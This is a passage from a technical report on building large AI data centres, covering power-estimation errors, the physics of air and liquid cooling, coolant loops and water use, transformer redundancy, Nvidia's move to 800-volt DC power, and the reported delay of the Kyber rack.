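The claim has several conditions. The site needs a cooling system that can supply the racks with liquid at 45°C, because colder liquid takes more power to produce. The developer has to build the space, network and electrical distribution for all 40,000 GPUs at the start, and the wiring and cooling at each rack must still handle Max-P. The scenario is also for inference, and Nvidia's documentation says training leaves less headroom. Nvidia still offers the software only as a preview and tells customers not to use it in production outside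 an authorised collaboration.

The published tests are encouraging but small. In Nvidia's own inference tests, described in a companion post, the software cut the power set aside for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW without reducing throughput. It cut the power set aside for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kW, enough for 35% more racks. That percentage can't be applied to a site planned at the rack's full 227 kW rating, because the test started from a much lower figure. In a five-rack cluster, Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, ran 19 servers on the power budget of 16, about 19% more hardware, and produced 24% more tokens per second, according to IT之家's *英伟达展示DSX MaxLPS技术，AI工厂每兆瓦token吞吐量最高提升40%* (2026).

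For an inference site, a planner could reasonably count on about the same gain as Lambda's and treat 40% as a target. It is safer to plan for the full rated power if the site has to run one large training job.

### Common errors in published figures

People often treat a site's peak draw as its average. The example site would use 1.75 terawatt-hours a year if it drew its peak of 200 MW around the clock, but about 1.17 terawatt-hours if its average draw is two-thirds of that peak. Treating the average as the peak is more dangerous for a developer, because a grid connection sized by dividing a year's energy by the hours in a year will be too small.

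People also confuse site power with IT power. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, to have 2.2 gigawatts (GW) of power supply and 1.8 GW of IT capacity, according to Epoch AI's data. Comparing the 2.2 GW figure with another site's IT power would overstate Abilene's relative IT capacity by 22%.

Announced or contracted capacity may be years away from use. Xie and colleagues report that Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and raised the plan to 5 GW in 2026, while the campus was still under construction. They put Abilene at 1.2 GW, below the 2.2 GW in the earlier estimate. To gauge what a site can run now, Epoch AI counts the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimates how much heat they can remove. It expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power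 about 80% of the time.

Chip counts can be wrong by a factor of two. A GB200 is a module with two GPUs, so a rack of 36 GB200s has 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that a report of 50,000 GB200 chips, for example, usually means 50,000 GPUs, but a reader who takes the name literally would count 100,000.

### How well the method works

Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, is the obvious test of the formula, but its published power figures probably come from the formula itself. Pilz and colleagues gave it 200,000 chips and about 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Estimation* later lowered the allowance for other equipment from 2.03 to 1.82 times the chip rating, and Epoch AI now lists 280 MW. The formula gives the same figure for 200,000 chips at 700 W, using the new factor and a PUE of 1.1.

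Abilene is a better test for recent hardware. SemiAnalysis expected the site to have 100,000 GB200, 200,000 GB300 and 400,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. At 132, 140 and 227 kW per rack, respectively, they would need 1.83 GW, close to the 1.8 GW of IT capacity in the same estimate. Adding 14% for other IT equipment raises the result to 2.09 GW, 16% above that capacity. The capacity is planned, not measured, and SemiAnalysis may have derived the chip count from it.

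Summit, a completed supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs and a power capacity of 13 MW in 2019. At 300 W each, the GPUs would draw 8.3 MW, and applying Epoch AI's GB200 factors gives an estimate of 14.5 MW of IT power. That is 11% too high if the 13 MW covers only the computer. If the 13 MW also includes cooling, the estimate at a PUE of 1.2 is 17.4 MW, about a third too high.

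Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between calculated and reported power for the machines whose owners reported it. This suggests the method ranks sites well, but a formula whose results were always a third too high could have the same correlation. When only the chip count is known, it is reasonable to allow for an error of 10% to 35%. For the example site, a 10% error would be 20 MW.

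## How to choose the cooling, and what it limits

The racks turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so an error in estimating a site's power causes an error in estimating its heat. At full load, the cooling at the example site has to remove 167 MW from the racks. Water can easily carry that much heat, but air can't in practice when each rack draws 120 kW. Because most existing halls rely on air, cooling is a serious obstacle to reusing old buildings and a much smaller one to building new sites.

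### How much air or water a rack needs

The heat that a stream of air or water removes depends on four quantities:

heat removed = density × specific heat × flow × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a material by 1 °C, and flow is the volume that passes each second. Warming a cubic metre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 million joules, roughly 3,500 times the 1,200 or so joules needed for a cubic metre of air.

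Cooling a 120 kW rack with air that warms by 15 °C takes a flow of 120,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15), or about 6.6 cubic metres a second. With water that warms by 10 °C, it takes 120,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4,180 × 10), or 0.00287 cubic metres a second, which is about 172 litres a minute. The table repeats the calculation for other racks.

| Rack | Power (kW) | Air (cubic metres a second) | Water (litres a minute) |
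|---|---|---|---|
| Older data centre | 15 | 0.8 | 22 |
| Dense air-cooled rack | 30 | 1.7 | 43 |
| GB200, as in the example | 120 | 6.6 | 172 |
| Vera Rubin at Max-P | 227 | 12.5 | 326 |
| Rubin Ultra design of 2025 | 600 | 33 | 861 |

The front of a rack is about 0.6 metres wide and 2 metres tall, so 6.6 cubic metres a second means an average air speed of 5.5 metres a second across the whole front. The air has to move faster inside, where the servers block much of the space. The fans would also use far too much power. In a given rack, the pressure needed to push air through grows with the square of the flow, so fan power grows with the cube, and four times the air takes 64 times the fan power. If the fans in a 30 kW rack used 5% of its power, or 1.5 kW, pushing enough air for 120 kW through the same rack would take 96 kW.

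### How to keep the chip below its temperature limit

A coolant that can carry a rack's heat may still leave the chips too hot, because the heat first has to pass from the chip to the coolant. The thermal resistance of this step is the temperature difference between chip and coolant divided by the chip's power. With coolant at 45 °C and an assumed chip limit of 85 °C, the difference can be at most 40 °C. A 1,200 W chip then needs a thermal resistance of 0.033 °C per watt or less, and a 2,300 W chip needs 0.017 °C per watt or less.

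Heat passes through several layers between the silicon and the coolant, including the paste or metal that fills the gap between the chip and the metal plate on top of it. Each layer uses up part of the 40 °C. The coolant also warms as it flows past. If it leaves at 55 °C, only 30 °C remains for the layers at the part of the chip nearest the outlet, so at 2,300 W their combined thermal resistance can be at most 0.013 °C per watt.

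Nvidia kept the supply temperature at 45 °C for Vera Rubin and reports nearly doubling thermal performance in the same rack footprint. That fits the calculation, in which the allowed thermal resistance falls by almost half as power rises from 1,200 W to 2,300 W. Part of the improvement comes from pipes and couplings that carry much more coolant.

Colder coolant is the other way to cool a hotter chip. With coolant at 35 °C, a plate with a resistance of 0.0174 could handle about 2,900 W instead of 2,300 W. But cold coolant is harder to produce in summer. Uptime Institute's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) describes how using liquid cooling to get more performance from chips tends to conflict with using it to do without chillers and water.

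### Air cooling and its disputed limit

In a conventional data hall, large air handlers along the walls blow cold air towards the fronts of the racks, and fans in the servers pull it through. Panels or curtains keep the hot exhaust from mixing with the cold supply. Blackridge Research's *Liquid Cooling Adoption Curve* ranks this setup among the cheapest and simplest options for racks drawing up to about 15 kW. It is also by far the most common. In Uptime Institute's industry survey, *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025), 75% of respondents used air handlers of this kind and 22% used direct liquid cooling.

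Estimates of the highest rack power that air can cool vary widely. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the limit at roughly 20 to 30 kW per rack, because the airflow needed above that is impractical. Most respondents to the Uptime Institute survey put the limit above 20 kW, but individual answers ranged from under 10 kW to 60 kW or more. Upsite, a company that sells airflow products, cites a survey by the trade association AFCOM in its blog post *The State of Data Center Cooling in 2026*. Some respondents to that survey would consider liquid cooling from 20 kW, and others thought air could cool racks of up to 80 kW.

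Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a limit. Uptime asked when air becomes too costly or inefficient, which depends on local electricity prices and on what the operator has already built. The physical limit also depends on the equipment. An 80 kW rack needs 4.4 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C, but only 2.7 if the servers can tolerate a rise of 25 °C. Tall servers leave room for large heat sinks and fans, so air can cool a rack with four of Nvidia's 10 kW H100 systems, but it would have much more trouble with 40 kW of thin, tightly packed trays. For an ordinary hall, 20 to 30 kW is a sensible planning limit, and even the optimistic estimate of 80 kW is well below the power draw of a GB200 rack.

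A rear-door heat exchanger is a radiator that replaces the back door of the rack and lets air cooling handle more power per rack. Hot air from the servers passes through it, heats the cold water in its pipes, and returns to the room at close to room temperature. These doors typically suit racks of about 20 to 50 kW, and somewhat more if the door has its own fans. The operator can keep ordinary air-cooled servers, but the fan problem remains because all the air still has to get through the rack. The water also has to be colder than the room, which usually means running chillers.

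### Liquid at the chip

Direct-to-chip cooling puts a metal cold plate on each chip and pumps coolant through fine channels inside it. Vertical pipes called manifolds feed the trays through couplings that seal when disconnected. Uptime Institute (2023) found that operators saw cold plates as the most viable form of liquid cooling because it needs the least refitting. In *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications*, Read and Schulz (2023, updated 2026) rank this method first in adoption, partly because server makers sell complete systems that fit standard cabinets.

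The method suits racks from about 20 kW to several hundred kW. Supermicro rates its current system for up to 360 kW per rack, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). That is comfortably more than a Vera Rubin rack needs, but a 600 kW rack would need a new design.

Earlier systems put plates only on the hottest chips and cooled the rest with fans. If the plates in a 120 kW rack capture 85% of the heat, the other 18 kW, more than an ordinary rack's total, goes into the room. Tyler Glenn of Danfoss, which makes hoses and couplings, says the industry is now moving from this hybrid to full liquid cooling (quoted in Stevens 2026, *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts*). Supermicro says all its Vera Rubin platforms will be fully liquid-cooled, and Nvidia's compute trays for the 72-GPU rack have no fans.

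In the 2025 Uptime Institute survey, 39% of respondents named the lack of standards across systems as one of the biggest barriers to direct liquid cooling, 38% named cost and 35% named doubts about reliability. Without common standards, a hall fitted with one supplier's cold plates can be awkward to convert for another supplier's racks.

Two-phase cooling also uses cold plates, but the liquid boils inside them. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat without raising the temperature, so the far end of the plate stays as cool as the near end. A refrigerant that absorbs 150 kilojoules per kilogram as it boils could cool a 120 kW rack with a flow of 0.8 kilograms a second, while water that warms by 10 °C would need 2.9. The method makes most sense for racks above 100 kW whose chips are too hot for ordinary cold plates. But the pipes have to handle vapour under pressure, and a layer of vapour can form over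 the hottest spot and insulate it. Many suitable refrigerants are fluorinated chemicals, which face tightening environmental rules. Since Nvidia still cools Rubin with liquid that doesn't boil, most developers have little reason to accept these drawbacks yet.

With immersion cooling, the operator lowers whole servers into a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The liquid touches every component, so the servers need no fans or cold plates, and a tank can handle 100 kW or more. But the usual oils hold less than half as much heat per litre as water and move slowly past the chips, which makes the hottest accelerators hard to cool. Tanks take up floor space, and technicians have to hoist a server out to repair it. Nvidia designs its 72-GPU racks around cold plates, so a developer who wants those racks can't choose immersion without a major redesign.

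### The two loops and the 45 °C supply

A site with cold plates normally has two loops of liquid. The inner loop runs through the racks, and the outer loop carries the heat outdoors. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger, moves heat from the inner loop to the outer one. In the heat exchanger, the two liquids flow on opposite sides of thin metal plates without mixing.

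Keeping the loops separate protects the cold plates, whose narrow channels ordinary dirt can block. The inner loop often holds treated water with about 25% propylene glycol, which slows corrosion and bacterial growth, but the pumps must move about 5% more liquid. The CDU also keeps the coolant warm enough to prevent condensation on the pipes and limits how much liquid can escape if a hose fails.

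ServerNews lists Supermicro's coolant distribution units (CDUs) for Vera Rubin at up to 1.8 MW of cooling capacity each, with one spare unit in each group. A 1.8 MW unit could cool 15 of the example site's racks, or seven Vera Rubin racks at full power. The example site would need about 93 units, plus spares.

The simplest outdoor equipment is a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans. It can cool water only to within several degrees of the outdoor air temperature. Suppose the water leaves the dry cooler 8 °C warmer than the air, and the coolant in the inner loop is another 4 °C warmer. The system can then supply coolant at 45 °C whenever the outdoor air is below 33 °C, but at 35 °C only when the air is below 23 °C, which rules out summer afternoons in most places.

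When the air is too warm, the site needs a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that uses a compressor to move heat from cold water to warmer air. Chillers use a lot of power when demand on the grid is highest. If a chiller moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity, removing 167 MW of heat takes about 42 MW of electricity. That exceeds the example's 33 MW allowance for all cooling and electrical losses, and would be enough to run another 21,000 accelerators at the example's 2,000 W each.

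Nvidia says that supplying cooling water at 45 °C lets data centres cool it with outdoor air, which saves money and power compared with a 35 °C design. This is true for much of the world, but in Abilene, Texas, summer afternoons often exceed 35 °C, so a site there would still need chillers or evaporative cooling for some hours of the year. The developer has to size the grid connection for those hours.

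### Water or electricity

Evaporating water is a cheaper way to remove heat in hot weather. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles through a stream of air and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. The water can become colder than the outdoor air, especially where the air is dry. Each litre that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a tower that removed all 167 MW this way would evaporate about 70 litres a second, or 6 million litres a day. It would also have to drain some water regularly to keep minerals from building up.

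A developer can save tens of megawatts of peak power by using millions of litres of water a day for cooling. PUE doesn't reflect this trade-off because it measures only electricity. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that new data centres routinely reach a PUE of 1.3 or better where the design and climate suit fresh-air or evaporative cooling. A data centre with dry cooling may be better for the local community, even if its PUE is slightly higher.

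The right choice depends on whether power or water is scarcer. If the grid connection is the limit, evaporation leaves more power for chips. In a dry region, as Cruzes points out, a plan based on computing needs can run into the limits of a water permit. Coolant at 45 °C makes the choice easier, because dry coolers can provide enough cooling for most of the year and the site can save evaporation for the hottest hours. A site that sprays water for 5% of the year at full load would evaporate about 110 million litres, compared with 2.2 billion if it sprayed all year.

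### Refitting an old hall

Old halls usually have enough cooling for their total power but can't concentrate it on a few dense racks. A hall with 200 racks of 15 kW each uses 3 MW. The same power would run only 25 racks of 120 kW, or 13 Vera Rubin racks, leaving most of the floor empty. To host all 100,000 accelerators, the owner would need the power of 56 such halls.

A full conversion requires water pipes in the hall, CDUs, new outdoor coolers and extensive rewiring. The floor may also need reinforcement, since a Vera Rubin rack weighs about two tonnes. Donnellan and colleagues warn that substantial upgrades to older data centres can be costly and may be impossible without interrupting the applications that run there. In the 2025 Uptime Institute survey, 46% of respondents counted ease of refitting among the most important tests of whether a liquid system was viable.

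A liquid-to-air sidecar is a cabinet beside the rack that cools the liquid with a radiator and fans. It avoids most of the plumbing because the heat goes into the room, where the existing air handlers remove it. Supermicro offers one for Vera Rubin. A sidecar is useful for a few racks in a hall with spare air cooling, but it loses the advantage of warm coolant because the room still needs cold air.

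Few public figures exist for the cost of such conversions. The best-documented case is Meta, which decided to start again. *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company wrote off $1.34 billion of data-centre work in late 2022 so that it could redesign for the heat of AI hardware. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12 million per megawatt for land, buildings and utility works, that money would pay for about 110 MW of new capacity. The write-off shows what building to the wrong design can cost, but it is a poor guide to the cost of converting a finished hall.

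A new building is clearly the better choice for a large training site. Refitting an old hall makes more sense for inference, which can run in smaller clusters, and for owners whose hall already has a large grid connection. Some operators may not need dense racks. Uptime Institute (2026) argues against treating higher density and liquid cooling as inevitable, and a company that runs smaller models can spread air-cooled servers across more racks. It would lose the fast links that join 72 GPUs, but those links matter much more for the largest models.

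### Leaks, blockages and failed pumps

Liquid cooling leaves little time to react to a failure. Suppose a 120 kW rack and its pipes hold 50 litres of coolant. If the coolant distribution unit stops removing heat but the liquid keeps circulating, the coolant warms by 10 °C in about 17 seconds. If the pumps stop, the chips overheat even sooner and have to slow down or shut off. The pumps therefore need backup power as much as the servers do.

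Gradual faults are harder to notice. Mainali (2026), in *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System*, warns that chip temperatures can stay steady while a filter clogs, because the pumps work harder to maintain the flow. By the time the temperature rises, the pumps may have no spare capacity left. Operators can catch such faults earlier by monitoring coolant pressure and how hard the pumps are working. Nvidia's management software also includes rapid leak detection, which matters because coolant can destroy live electronics.

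Leaks have delayed AI hardware before. Press reports in 2025 described leaks and overheating in early GB200 racks, although Nvidia's suppliers had fixed enough of the problems to increase shipments by midyear.

Public data on how often liquid-cooled racks fail would be more useful than such reports, but little exists. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, cooling was the main cause of 13% of respondents' most recent serious incidents, while power was the main cause of 56%. Only 85 people answered that question, and most data centres still use air cooling, so the result can't show whether liquid cooling is more or less reliable.

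### How long cooling equipment takes to arrive

Linesight's *Supply chain*, a 2026 review by a construction consultancy, puts lead times for chillers, air handlers and cooling towers at about 20 to 43 weeks worldwide. In the United States and Canada, most mechanical equipment takes about 26 to 40 weeks, and lead times have been stable. Prefabricated cooling modules take about 38 weeks, up from 32 in 2024. Large generators take 100 to 105 weeks, so electrical equipment is much more likely to delay a project than cooling equipment. Linesight expects standard cooling equipment in North America to cost 10% to 12% more in late 2026 than in early 2024, a modest rise given so much new demand.

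CDUs may be harder to get than chillers. In 2025 Joe Capes, chief executive of the cooling company LiquidStack, told Fierce Network that demand was four to five times supply and that some competitors had lead times of a year (*AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*). Capes had an interest in making rivals look slow, since LiquidStack had just doubled its American manufacturing capacity. Even if his claim was accurate, a year is less than half the 128-week average lead time for power transformers.

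Manufacturers can also expand CDU production faster than transformer production, because pumps, plate heat exchangers and hoses are ordinary industrial products. Network World (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Dell'Oro that the liquid-cooling market nearly doubled in 2025, to almost $3 billion. Vincent (2026), in *DCF Tours*, describes CoolIT's Calgary factory, where direct liquid cooling has moved from specialist engineering to industrial-scale production. Stevens reports that, for small parts, Danfoss orders more material than its customers forecast and has distributors keep a minimum stock for rush orders.

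In an autumn 2025 survey by Uptime Institute (2026), 30% of data-centre operators expected supply disruptions to affect cooling equipment over the following two to three years, more than for any other category. In describing past disruptions, they named backup power supplies and power distribution more often than any other facility equipment.

### Whether cooling stops deployment

Surveys show that most existing data halls aren't ready for the newest racks. In AFCOM's 2026 survey, as Upsite reports, 39% of respondents said their current cooling didn't meet all their requirements, and only 36% had deployed any liquid cooling. Donnellan and colleagues found that 76% of operators had no rack of 30 kW or more. But these results are weak evidence that cooling will severely slow the few large companies building new halls, because the surveys count a small corporate data centre as much as a huge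 AI campus.

Evidence from new sites, however, suggests that customers can install liquid cooling at scale. Supermicro began shipping liquid-cooled Vera Rubin racks in September 2026, according to ServerNews, and Dell had already started. Supermicro also told DataCenterNews that it had deployed liquid-cooled AI facilities with more than 100,000 GPUs, the scale of the example site. Suppliers tend to emphasise their successes, but racks that need liquid cooling would be unlikely to sell in volume if customers couldn't provide it.

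Around the time of Blackwell's launch, Fierce Network's *Could GPU power levels break the data center ecosystem?* described liquid cooling as an emerging answer to the heat, but called power supply the trickier problem. Lucas Beran of Dell'Oro told the outlet that suppliers had no standard products for delivering 120 kW to a rack and that utilities couldn't keep up with demand. Cooling suppliers have since largely met the need. A developer who orders chillers and CDUs at the start of construction can expect them within about a year, while a transformer ordered the same day would take about two and a half years on average.

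## How to bring the electricity from the substation to the chip

Electricity arrives at a large AI site at more than 100,000 volts and has to reach the chips at less than one volt. The equipment that lowers the voltage, switches the current and provides backup during failures needs far more capacity than the site's power rating.

### The chain from the grid to the rack

The table shows the path of power through a typical American site. The voltages inside the building come from *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and those beside the chip come from *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026). The losses are rough engineering values for modern equipment near full load.

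| Device | Voltage | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substation power transformer | 138–345 kV AC to 34.5 kV AC | 0.3–0.5% |
| Medium-voltage switchgear and cables | 34.5 kV AC | 0.1–0.3% |
| Distribution transformer | 34.5 kV AC to 480 V AC | about 1% |
| Backup supply | 480 V AC | 3–5% |
| Busway | 480 V AC | about 1% |
| Rack power supply | 480 V AC to 48–54 V DC | 2.5–4% |
| Regulators beside the chip | 48–54 V DC to 12 V, then to 0.6–0.8 V | 10–15% |

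At the midpoints of these ranges, about 79% of the electricity bought for computing reaches the silicon.

The current rises as transformers lower the voltage. The example site's full load is about 530 amperes per wire at 230 kV, 3,500 at 34.5 kV and 254,000 at 480 V. Developers therefore run medium-voltage cables up to the data halls and put the distribution transformers just outside. The switchgear splits the supply into separate branches, so a damaged cable shuts down only part of the site.

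The usual backup supply converts alternating current to direct current, connects it to a battery, and converts it back. The battery carries the load until diesel generators start. Some operators avoid the double conversion by putting small batteries in the racks instead. Lee and colleagues cite a potential energy saving of about 10%, but a modern backup supply loses less than that in total, so the figure probably describes older equipment.

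From there, the current flows through a busway, a long enclosed set of metal bars above a row of racks. Short cables carry it from the busway to each rack.

At the same midpoints, losses outside the racks come to about 12 MW at the example site, a little over a third of the 33 MW allowance for cooling and losses. Losses inside the racks count as IT power, so moving power supplies out of the rack can raise a site's PUE without using any more electricity.

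### The last few centimetres

The regulators sit next to the chip because the current it draws is so large. At 2,000 A, a path with a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm wastes 80 W. Zahner and colleagues report projections that processors will reach 2,000 A by 2028, but Rubin probably draws that much already. If three-quarters of its 2,300 W goes to circuits running at 0.8 V, those circuits draw about 2,200 A.

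The current also rises by 2,000 A or more per microsecond when a GPU goes from idle to full load. The regulators can't respond that fast, so capacitors on the board and in the chip's package supply the first burst of charge. The voltage can stray only 5% to 10% from its target. If a 0.7 V supply has a 5% tolerance and the current suddenly rises by 1,000 A, the impedance of the whole path can be at most 35 millionths of an ohm.

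One remedy is to mount the regulators underneath the processor instead of beside it. In simulations by Zahner and colleagues, moving a regulator from 50 millimetres away to directly below the chip nearly halved the loop's inductance, the property that slows changes in current. This is a hard problem for chip and board designers, but it has little effect on how fast a developer can build a site.

### How many transformers the site needs

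A transformer has to carry more current than the useful power alone would require, because most AC equipment draws current that is slightly out of step with the voltage or distorted. The power factor is the ratio of useful power to the product of voltage and current. At a power factor of 0.95, the 200 MW site needs 200 ÷ 0.95, or about 211 MVA, of transformer capacity.

If a site relied on a single transformer of that size, a failure would leave the site without power, and a replacement could take years. Developers therefore usually install enough transformers to carry the full load with one out of service. The table shows some ways to do this.

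| Number of units | Rating of each (MVA) | Total installed (MVA) | Capacity with one unit out (MVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 220 | 440 | 220 |
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 240 |
| 4 | 80 | 320 | 240 |
| 5 | 55 | 275 | 220 |

Using more transformers reduces the total capacity needed, but each one needs its own breakers, foundations and place in a factory's queue. Three 120 MVA units are a reasonable compromise. In normal operation, each carries about 70 MVA, or 59% of its rating.

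This arrangement is too small for the more cautious estimate of 250 MW, which comes to 263 MVA. If one unit failed, the other two would be about 10% overloaded. Operators can tolerate that for some hours, though it ages the insulation faster. A developer who expects such a load should instead order units of about 135 MVA.

With redundancy, ten sites like the example would order 30 large transformers instead of 20. An owner with several similar campuses could keep one shared spare instead of one per site, provided the voltages match and the owner can accept weeks at reduced power while a crew moves the spare.

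The extra unit also gives the developer some protection against late delivery. One 120 MVA transformer can supply 114 MW, enough to open more than half the site, and two can supply all of it. If the third arrives late, the developer can start without it, as long as the utility, the customers and the lenders accept the risk of having no spare.

Equipment inside the site is also redundant. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes the company's current design, in which each rack has four feeds and can run on any three. If a developer applied the same rule to distribution transformers of 3 MVA each, the example site would need 94 of them instead of about 70. With the substation units included, the 200 MW site would have about 640 MVA of transformers, not counting any on the utility's side.

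An owner short of equipment could reasonably give training halls less backup power than inference halls. A training job that loses power can restart from its last saved state, while a service with users waiting can't pause as easily.

### Why dense racks strain a 54-volt design

In today's racks, a pair of copper busbars carries direct current to every tray at about 54 V. The table compares the current needed at that voltage with the current at 800 V.

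| Rack | Power (kW) | Current at 54 V (A) | Current at 800 V (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, as in the example | 120 | 2,200 | 150 |
| Vera Rubin at Max-P | 227 | 4,200 | 280 |
| Rubin Ultra design of 2025 | 600 | 11,100 | 750 |
| One-megawatt rack | 1,000 | 18,500 | 1,250 |

Resistive loss grows with the square of the current, so raising the voltage from 54 V to 800 V cuts the loss by a factor of (800 ÷ 54)², or about 220, for the same power and conductor. For example, a busbar with an assumed resistance of 30 millionths of an ohm would lose 150 W at 2,200 A, 3.7 kW at 11,100 A, and 17 W at 750 A.

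That factor makes the energy saving sound larger than it is, since even 3.7 kW is only 0.6% of a 600 kW rack's power. The bigger problems are that the heat is concentrated in a few bars and connectors, and that thick copper and large power supplies take up space the designer wants for chips.

Copper supply is a weaker argument. Nvidia estimated in a 2025 post that a one-megawatt rack needs up to 200 kg of copper busbars and a one-gigawatt data centre up to half a million tons. But a thousand of those racks, which together draw one gigawatt, would need only 200 tonnes. Nvidia probably meant half a million pounds, or about 227 tonnes, and that much copper costs very little compared with the rest of the site.

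Nvidia's plans suggest that 54 V will remain usable for a while. According to Huntington and Tu, the first generation of its rack power equipment supports 145 kW, the version for Vera Rubin supports 330 kW, and a fully liquid-cooled successor will support 570 kW. Racks close to the 600 kW design are therefore possible without changing the voltage, although they would be awkward to build.

Higher voltage also helps between racks. Nvidia says an 800 V DC busway carries 85% more power than a 415 V AC one through the same size of conductor, or needs 45% less copper for the same power. Most of this gain comes from the higher power per wire. Each of the three wires in a 415 V AC system carries about 240 W per ampere, while each of the two wires in an 800 V DC system carries 400 W, which is 67% more. The same calculation gives an advantage of only 44% over the 480 V AC common in the United States.

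### The move to 800 volts, stage by stage

Nvidia wants to move operators gradually to 800-volt direct current (800 VDC), and in its white paper it expects AC and DC equipment to coexist for the foreseeable future. Each stage in the table moves the conversion from AC to DC further from the chips.

| Equipment | Where it converts AC to 800 VDC | Approximate capacity | Nvidia's timing |
|---|---|---|---|
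| Power rack | Beside the computing racks | 660 kW | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power centre | At the end of a row | 2 MW | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| DC power block | Outside the data hall | 4.8 MW | For new sites, after the power centre |
| Direct-conversion block | Outside the hall, straight from 34.5 kV | 10 MW | Towards 2029 |

The power rack is the only part of this plan that was due in 2026. Tarre reported in August that it works with a building's existing AC supply and needs no change to the electrical system (*NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories*, 2026). It still takes up floor space in the row and needs 12 to 24 heavy AC cables. TrendForce found that the power rack is optional for Vera Rubin customers and that wider use should come with Rubin Ultra (TechNews, *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用*, 2026).

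A Vera Rubin rack fed this way still runs at 54 V inside, because another converter lowers the 800 V at the rack. The power rack is therefore unlikely to save much energy. Its immediate benefit is room for batteries and spare power supplies that don't fit in the computing rack.

The larger gains depend on carrying 800 V all the way to the trays. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a converter for Kyber, the Rubin Ultra rack, that takes 800 V down to about 12 V next to the GPU and uses 26% less area than a design with more conversion steps. Zahner and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of up to 5% when a site converts to 800 V at its entrance and removes the stages in between. At the example site, 5% would be 10 MW, enough for another 5,000 accelerators. The gain would be smaller at a site that had already replaced its central backup supply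 with rack batteries.

### Arcs, grounding and rival layouts

Direct current is harder to interrupt than alternating current. On a 60-hertz grid, the current falls to zero 120 times a second, and an electric arc can go out each time. Direct current doesn't regularly fall to zero, so an arc at a loose connector can keep burning.

Conventional breakers can take about 20 milliseconds to clear a DC fault. Solid-state breakers, which use transistors instead of moving contacts, can clear one in less than a millisecond. However, Huntington and Tu expect the first systems to use conventional breakers, because solid-state ones still need certification, lower costs and a larger supply. DC is safer than AC in one respect, because the converters that produce it can limit the current during a fault, while an AC grid can feed far more current into a short circuit.

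Technicians also have to plug in racks safely. Nvidia's connector is partly based on electric-car charging. An upstream switch closes only when the plug is locked in place and opens before the plug can be released.

The industry hasn't settled on how to ground the system. Nvidia is evaluating four methods, including connecting the midpoint between the two conductors to ground through a large resistor. The resistor keeps fault currents small enough to protect people but large enough to detect. A direct connection to ground makes faults easier to find but allows much larger fault currents.

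Two wiring layouts are also competing. *Megawatt racks are coming* (2026), by the power equipment maker Flex, contrasts Nvidia's single 800 V conductor with the Open Compute Project's Mount Diablo design, which has one conductor at +400 V and another at −400 V. Both provide 800 V in total, but in the Mount Diablo design neither conductor is more than 400 V from ground. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) presents the ±400 V layout as ready for use with existing converters. Early buyers could end up with a hall that suits only some suppliers' racks.

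The companies are trying to avoid this. Nvidia published a joint white paper with Google and Microsoft in March 2026, and more than 80 manufacturers are building to the shared specification, according to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. The section on solid-state transformers was only at version 0.3 in July.

Building codes will probably delay 800-volt direct current (VDC) installations rather than prevent them. In the Substack post *Code Compatibility of 800 Volt Direct Current Architectures*, jasonagee argues that the main American and international standards don't prohibit 800 VDC, although many practitioners have never worked with it. Suppliers can certify the power rack under existing rules for IT equipment. But power centres and power blocks spread 800 V through the building, so local inspectors will have to approve a type of installation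 that few of them know.

### The reported delay to Kyber

On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis said that the Kyber rack with 144 GPU packages had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026) attributes the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board that is proving hard to manufacture. Computing trays plug into one side of the midplane and switch trays into the other. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* (龙) describes it as a 78-layer board that replaces more than 20,000 cables.

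SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had cancelled its fallback, which joined two current racks, because cloud companies objected to the layout and the work of running it. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covers the same claims, but all these reports rely on SemiAnalysis, so they don't confirm one another.

Nvidia denied the delay and said its product roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A week later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines but didn't address the Kyber rumours (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). SemiAnalysis named a specific and plausible fault, and Nvidia's reply was general, so 2028 is the safer date for planning.

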